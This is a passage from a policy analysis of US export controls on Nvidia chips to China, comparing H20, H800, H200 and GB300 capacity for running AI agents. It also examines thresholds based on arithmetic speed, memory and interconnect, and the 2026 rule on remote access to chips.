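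The ByteDance agents had a coordination problem of the kind Trammell describes. Within an hour, all four had built their training data mainly from the same public collection, and they tested few alternatives afterward. Four thousand copies might not have explored much more than these four did. But the agents shared their models freely, and after hour 21 every new best result combined the work of several agents.

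### What companies have trained on H800s and H20s

The bottleneck is less severe if companies can train good models on compliant chips, as DeepSeek did with H800s. It trained V3 on 2,048 of them in under two months, using about 2.8 million chip-hours by its own account. V3 matched leading models of the time despite the H800's slower links.

Based on arithmetic speed alone, the same run would need about 19 million H20-hours. The same number of H20s would take more than a year, and finishing in two months would take nearly 14,000 of them. These estimates are probably too high, because the H20's faster NVLink and memory should let it run closer to its rated speed than the H800 does. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training on H800s reaches only 15 to 35 percent of the chip's rated speed. Tencent has reportedly used H20s to train large models, which is plausible, even if slow, because China has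 about 13 H20s for every H800.

Later evidence is less direct. Denain and Wu assume, in pricing the MiniMax and Z.ai models, that the companies trained them on H800s. The ByteDance campaign of 2026 used chips with 80 GB of HBM3 memory, which fits both the H100 and the H800. At the value of 0.25 per H20 worked out above, about 130 H20s could replace its 32 chips. H20 owners could therefore refine small models easily, but training a new large model from scratch, or running any experiment near that size, would be much harder.

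### Dividing a stock between agents and experiments

A hypothetical laboratory has 10,000 H20s and 2,000 H800s. One H20 can run 3 agents and one H800 can run 10, rounding down from the middle case in the previous section. An H800 supplies one unit of experiment compute and an H20 supplies 0.15. Each agent needs a fixed amount of experiment compute, e, to do anything useful.

Moving an H20 from experiments to agents gains 20 agents (3 ÷ 0.15) for each unit of experiments lost, while moving an H800 gains 10. The laboratory should therefore use its H20s for agents first and its H800s for experiments first. If all the H20s run agents and all the H800s run experiments, it has 30,000 agents and 2,000 units of experiments, or one H800 for every 15 agents.

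If agents need less than that, the H800s have spare capacity and some of them should run agents too. With one H800 for every 50 agents (e = 0.02), and z H800s moved to agents,

2,000 − z = 0.02 × (30,000 + 10z), so z ≈ 1,167,

and the laboratory supports about 41,700 agents. If agents need more, some H20s have to run experiments, although they do it poorly. With one H800 per agent (e = 1), and x H20s left on agents,

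2,000 + 0.15 × (10,000 − x) = 3x, so x ≈ 1,111,

and the laboratory supports only about 3,300 agents. Almost nine-tenths of the H20s now run experiments.

The same method gives the value of one more chip in each situation:

| Situation | Agents supported | Added by one more H20 | Added by one more H800 | Value of an H20 in H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H800 of experiments per 50 agents | 41,700 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 0.30 |
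| One H800 of experiments per agent | 3,300 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| The same, with much of the experiment time spent writing | 4,200 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| The same as the second row, but H20s can't run the experiments | 2,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The third row uses 0.25, the value from the ByteDance mix. In the last row, the experiments are too large or too urgent for H20s, so more than 9,000 of the H20s are idle and buying another would add nothing.

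An extra H20 adds about 18 times as many agents when experiments are light as when they are heavy. Heavy experiments only halve its value relative to an H800, because they reduce the number of agents that every chip can support. A count of how many agents the H20s could run would be the same in the first two rows.

The fixed ratio is the harshest possible assumption, equivalent to a σ of zero. A real laboratory could keep some agents busy with analysis and coding, or have them think longer about each experiment. If its agents could reach the same results with half the experiments by choosing them better, the number of agents in the second row would rise from 3,300 to 6,400. Buying another 10,000 H20s instead would raise it only to 4,800.

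## Why thresholds based on arithmetic speed can miss inference capacity

US export rules restrict arithmetic speed the most, but running an AI agent depends less on arithmetic speed than running its experiments does. Nvidia has repeatedly reduced whichever property a rule limited and kept the rest, which is why the H800 has slow links between chips and the H20 has slow arithmetic. Since late 2024 the government has also restricted memory in several ways, but the general thresholds for data-center chips still use only total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

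### The first limits on memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory itself, which Chinese companies such as Huawei need for their own accelerators. The control covers memory that moves more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter of its package, but not memory already packaged with a processor if the combined product's main function is processing. For a few months, a Chinese company therefore needed a license to buy this memory separately but could buy 96 GB of it inside an H20 without one.

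The government ended that in April 2025 with a letter to Nvidia instead of a published rule. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the letter required a license for the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. It did not include arithmetic speed as a criterion. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and it did not mention inference. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, though AMD had to follow a similar requirement for its MI308.

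Nvidia soon designed a product around the new limit, but the limit made it much worse at decode than the H20. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the limit was 1,400 GB/s and that Nvidia was preparing a graphics card for China, the RTX 6000D, with 1,398 GB/s. The margin was even thinner than the H20's under the TPP threshold. The card has only about a third of the H20's bandwidth, so a buyer would need three of them to match one H20, and would then have to connect them.

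The requirement blocked H20 sales for only about three months. In July 2025 the government said it would grant licenses, and in August President Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of the revenue. But China limited imports, so sales did not resume.

### A bandwidth limit for H200 sales

The terms for the H200 are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026. The H200 still needs a license. What changed is how officials treat the application. Before, they presumed that they would refuse it, and now they decide case by case if the chip has

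TPP < 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth < 6,500 GB/s.

High-bandwidth memory is a stacked form of DRAM, the ordinary type of working memory. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, reaches about three-quarters of each limit. The bureau's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so the limits seem to have been set just high enough to include it. The B300 exceeds both limits.

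The January terms are harder to design around than the 2022 rule, which Nvidia avoided by reducing one property of its chips. A chip must now stay below both limits to qualify. A B300 with its arithmetic speed cut to the level of an H200 would still have 8,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so officials would still apply a presumption of denial.

However, if Nvidia cut the same chip's arithmetic speed all the way to the H20's level, its TPP and density could fall below the general thresholds. The chip would then need no license under those thresholds, so a limit that covers only license applications would not apply. Only another letter, or an existing one that covers the chip, would stop the sale.

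The terms also cap exports of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the seller has shipped of that chip to customers in the United States, measured in TPP. Measuring in bandwidth or units would give the same cap, because both amounts refer to the same chip. A chip made only for China, as Nvidia's H20 was, has no American sales, so if it needs a license, its cap is zero.

An American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment and confirm four figures: TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip. The last two have no limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires any memory traffic left out of the interconnect figure to be counted in the DRAM figure, so a seller can't omit it from both. But a designer could still put extra memory at the far end of a fast link and count that traffic as interconnect, avoiding the DRAM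 limit.

### Twelve million TPP in different chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The bureau reaffirmed that opinion in 2014.

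The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that position on November 19. A seller now needs a license to ship advanced chips if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provided such computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, are exempt.

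"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dividing by each chip's TPP gives the size of the allowance:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

12,000,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 5,067 H20s.

The table shows what the largest whole number of chips within the limit would supply if all of them counted. The last column uses the rough values from the benchmarks section, with one GB300 as the unit.

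| Chip | Number within 12 million TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory capacity (TB) | Agent capacity (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 214 | 1,710 | 58 | 214 |
| H100 | 757 | 2,540 | 61 | 30 |
| A100 | 2,403 | 4,810 | 192 | 31 to 58 |
| H20 | 5,067 | 20,270 | 486 | 30 to 250 |

Together, 5,067 H20s have eight times the memory bandwidth and memory capacity of 757 H100s. But companies' measurements suggest that one H20 is worth about 0.2 to 0.5 of an H100 or H800 for running agents, so the H20s would do only 1.3 to 3.3 times as much work as the H100s.

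As the GB300 row shows, GB300s can run about seven times as many agents as H100s within the same limit, or some 12,000 agents of DeepSeek V4 Pro at NVIDIA's figure of 57.5 per chip. Because TPP does not count the GB300's memory and links, the limit is loosest for the newest chips unless the H20 is close to the top of its range.

A limit per data center also works poorly for inference, whatever unit it uses. The limit of 12 million TPP applies to one data center or to several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A large training run needs its chips connected, but research agents can run at separate sites because each copy of V4 Pro needs only two or three older servers and can work without contact with other copies. A company that rented 757 H100s from each of 50 unrelated operators would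 have nearly 38,000 of them, and it could divide its agents among the sites with its own software. It is uncertain whether officials would treat such sites as linked, but the company would find it much harder to use them for one training run.

The exemption for recommender systems is also hard to enforce. The chips that recommend videos during the day could run AI agents at night, and an inventory of the data center would look the same either way.

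### Are H20s counted at all?

According to Morrison Foerster, the new control covers items classified in the export rules under 3A090, except for the part on high-bandwidth memory, and 4A090, along with related items. 3A090 contains the thresholds for chips, and 4A090 covers computers built with those chips. The H20 falls below both tiers of the chip thresholds, so on its specifications it is not a covered item. An operator could fill a data center with H20s and rent them to a Chinese company without the sale needing a license under this control. The new license requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also applies only to covered items, so it excludes H20s too.

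The limit is harder to apply to a data center that mixes H20s with covered chips. Suppose one offers Chinese customers 700 H100s, with a total of 11.1 million TPP, and 1,000 H20s, with 2.4 million. The site exceeds the limit if every chip counts, but not if only covered chips do. The Bureau of Industry and Security writes that it wants to restrict access to significant volumes of advanced chips, which favors counting only covered chips. It also writes of a "computing power level" at which customers could train or run advanced models, which fits counting every chip. The bureau is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of totaling TPP as key issues to raise.

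The 2025 letter to Nvidia doesn't fill the gap, because it covered only sales to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever they operate. It didn't cover sales to a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent that buys H20s and rents them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) took the same approach to the listed chips in guidance of May 31, but allowed bona fide data centers to keep using the ones they already had.

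The omission of memory from the limit matters little for existing H20s. Only about 44,000 are known to have gone to a buyer outside China, and the rest are already where Chinese companies can use them without a foreign data center. Those 44,000 together have 104 million TPP, though, which is nearly nine times the limit. The omission would matter much more for a new chip with slow arithmetic and the memory of a B300. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was meant to bring the rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipment. The chip thresholds already left out memory, and the bureau carried that omission over to remote access.

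### The argument over what to limit

Analysts at two American think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Council on Foreign Relations, want export policy to give weight to memory and inference, as do several ChinaTalk authors. They point out that running models now takes up a large share of AI computing, and that the H20 is much better at it than one would expect from its TPP.

There is some evidence that thresholds based on arithmetic speed can miss inference capacity. In the middle case above, H20s would run most of the agents that China's legal Nvidia stock could support, and they are also well suited to generating text during reinforcement learning. The stronger claim, that the H20 beats the H100 or H800 across an agent's whole workload, has less support, because no company's measurements show it.

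It is also unclear how much an earlier ban on the H20 would have achieved. Chinese buyers spent about $18 billion on 1.5 million H20s, which are worth 300,000 to 750,000 H800s for agent work. At $2 an hour per chip, the same money would have rented about 255,000 H800s for four years, and renting abroad was legal at the time. The real difference is smaller because buyers also had to pay for servers and electricity, which rent includes. A ban would probably have taken away a good part of this capacity, but it would not have removed all of it while Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad.

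Defenders of arithmetic thresholds reply that the government meant them to limit training. They do this fairly well, as the earlier estimate for a DeepSeek-V3 run on H20s suggests. But this defense has weakened as the government's aims have grown. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models, and thresholds chosen for training are poorly suited to limiting inference.

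Defenders of TPP thresholds also argue that they are simple, because an exporter can work out TPP from a data sheet and officials can add it up across a data center. That is a good reason not to regulate by benchmark scores, but hardly a reason to leave out memory bandwidth. Bandwidth and memory capacity are on the same data sheet, and they don't depend on the number format or on whether Nvidia has included sparsity. Since January the bureau has trusted laboratories to check all of these figures.

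The claim that the thresholds have held back China's total computing power has better support, given the shortages and the rise in H200 prices described earlier. But Beijing caused some of the shortage itself by keeping H200s waiting in Hong Kong. The limits have also held back memory much less than arithmetic. The four older Nvidia models in China account for about four times as large a share of the world's memory bandwidth as of its arithmetic speed.

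Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, say the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking by leaving the Chinese market to companies such as Huawei. The market for Chinese-made chips has grown. These chips supply about a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's total, and Nvidia's share of sales in China has fallen below 60 percent, according to IDC.

It is harder to say how much of this growth the controls caused. Beijing kept most H20s and H200s out even after Washington allowed them, so a looser American policy would not have guaranteed Nvidia the sales. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes how the rules of late 2024 and early 2025 tightened controls on chipmaking equipment as well as on chips. The control on high-bandwidth memory also affects Huawei directly. The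 controls on finished chips probably increased demand for Chinese ones, while the controls on equipment and memory limited how many Chinese factories could make.

### What each alternative measure would catch

Any single limit misses a chip that is useful for running agents. The table tests four limits, with the thresholds chosen for illustration:

| Product | TPP of 4,800 or more | Bandwidth of 3 TB/s or more | Capacity of 80 GB or more | Links of 600 GB/s or more |
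|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| H800 | caught | caught | caught | missed |
| H20 | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Apple Mac Studio (512 GB) | missed | missed | caught | missed |

A limit on memory bandwidth would most directly address the gap that the H20 exploited. The simplest way around it is to sell chips just below the limit, as with the RTX 6000D, and let buyers use more of them. A density measure like the one for TPP could discourage that. Designers could also avoid DRAM. The first chip from the American company Groq keeps the model's weights in memory on the processor itself, which it can read at about 80 TB/s, and none of that counts as DRAM bandwidth under the January definition. Each chip holds only 230 MB, so V4 Pro's weights alone would take almost 4,000 of them, but a designer with a strong reason could build larger versions.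 A strict bandwidth limit would also block some high-end graphics cards, as well as chips for weather forecasting and fluid simulation, which often spend more time reading memory than calculating.

A limit on memory capacity is the easiest to evade. Chip designers can put less memory on each chip and rely on the links between chips, and operators can move caches to the server's ordinary memory or to drives. Model developers can do even more by shrinking the cache itself. V4 Pro's cache is less than a sixtieth the size of Llama 3.1 70B's for the same text, so a capacity limit that seemed tight in 2024 would be loose now. The limit would also catch harmless products, such as workstations for film and engineering and the Mac Studio, a desktop computer that Apple has sold with up to 512 GB. That is more memory than six A100s have in total, but the Mac Studio's processor is far too slow to serve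 many agents.

The government tried an interconnect limit in 2022, but the slower links of the A800 and H800 slow decode only a little. A much lower limit would have more effect. An ordinary PCIe 5.0 connection, which graphics cards use, carries about 64 GB/s each way. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model, transfers for an 8,000-token input would take about 560 milliseconds over that link, compared with 180 on the H800. The arithmetic takes 140. Operators could avoid some of this delay by giving each chip whole layers of the model, or by choosing models that fit on fewer chips.

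A clear advantage of low interconnect limits is that they don't affect most consumer products, since games and office work don't need fast links between chips. But they would block exports for scientific computing clusters, and they would hurt large training runs and the largest models more than they would hurt a company that runs thousands of copies of a small model.

Measured agent throughput would come closest to what the government now wants to restrict, because it combines all of these properties, but it is also the hardest to turn into law. Software changes alone can double or triple a chip's throughput, as doubleAI and Ant Group found, so a chip could pass at export and exceed the limit a few months later. Sellers would have a strong incentive to submit badly tuned software, and the result would depend on which model the test used. Such a limit would also restrict chips for ordinary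 customer service and office assistants, which do the same kind of work as research agents.

Officials could avoid the software problem by calculating a score from the specifications. Let s be the share of an H100's working time that memory bandwidth limits, and let arithmetic limit the rest. An H20's score relative to an H100 is then

1 ÷ (s ÷ 1.19 + (1 − s) ÷ 0.15).

The score is about 0.2 when s is 0.3 and 0.5 when s is 0.8, so the formula can reproduce the measured range. But it needs a fixed value of s, which operators can change. If they use H20s only for decode and other chips to process the input, as several Chinese companies do, the H20s become more valuable than the score suggests. A rule that requires a license for any chip exceeding either a limit on arithmetic speed or a separate limit on bandwidth doesn't depend on how operators divide the work.

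The same approach could apply to data centers, but a bandwidth limit would overcorrect for H20s. A second limit equal to the bandwidth of 757 H100s, about 2,540 TB/s, would reduce the number of H20s a data center could provide from 5,067 to 634. Those 634 would do only 17 to 42 percent of the H100s' agent work. To allow the same amount of agent work as 757 H100s, the limit would have to be between 1,500 and 3,800 H20s. The equivalent limit for GB300s would be about 30, but the 12 million TPP limit and the added bandwidth limit would each allow more than 200.
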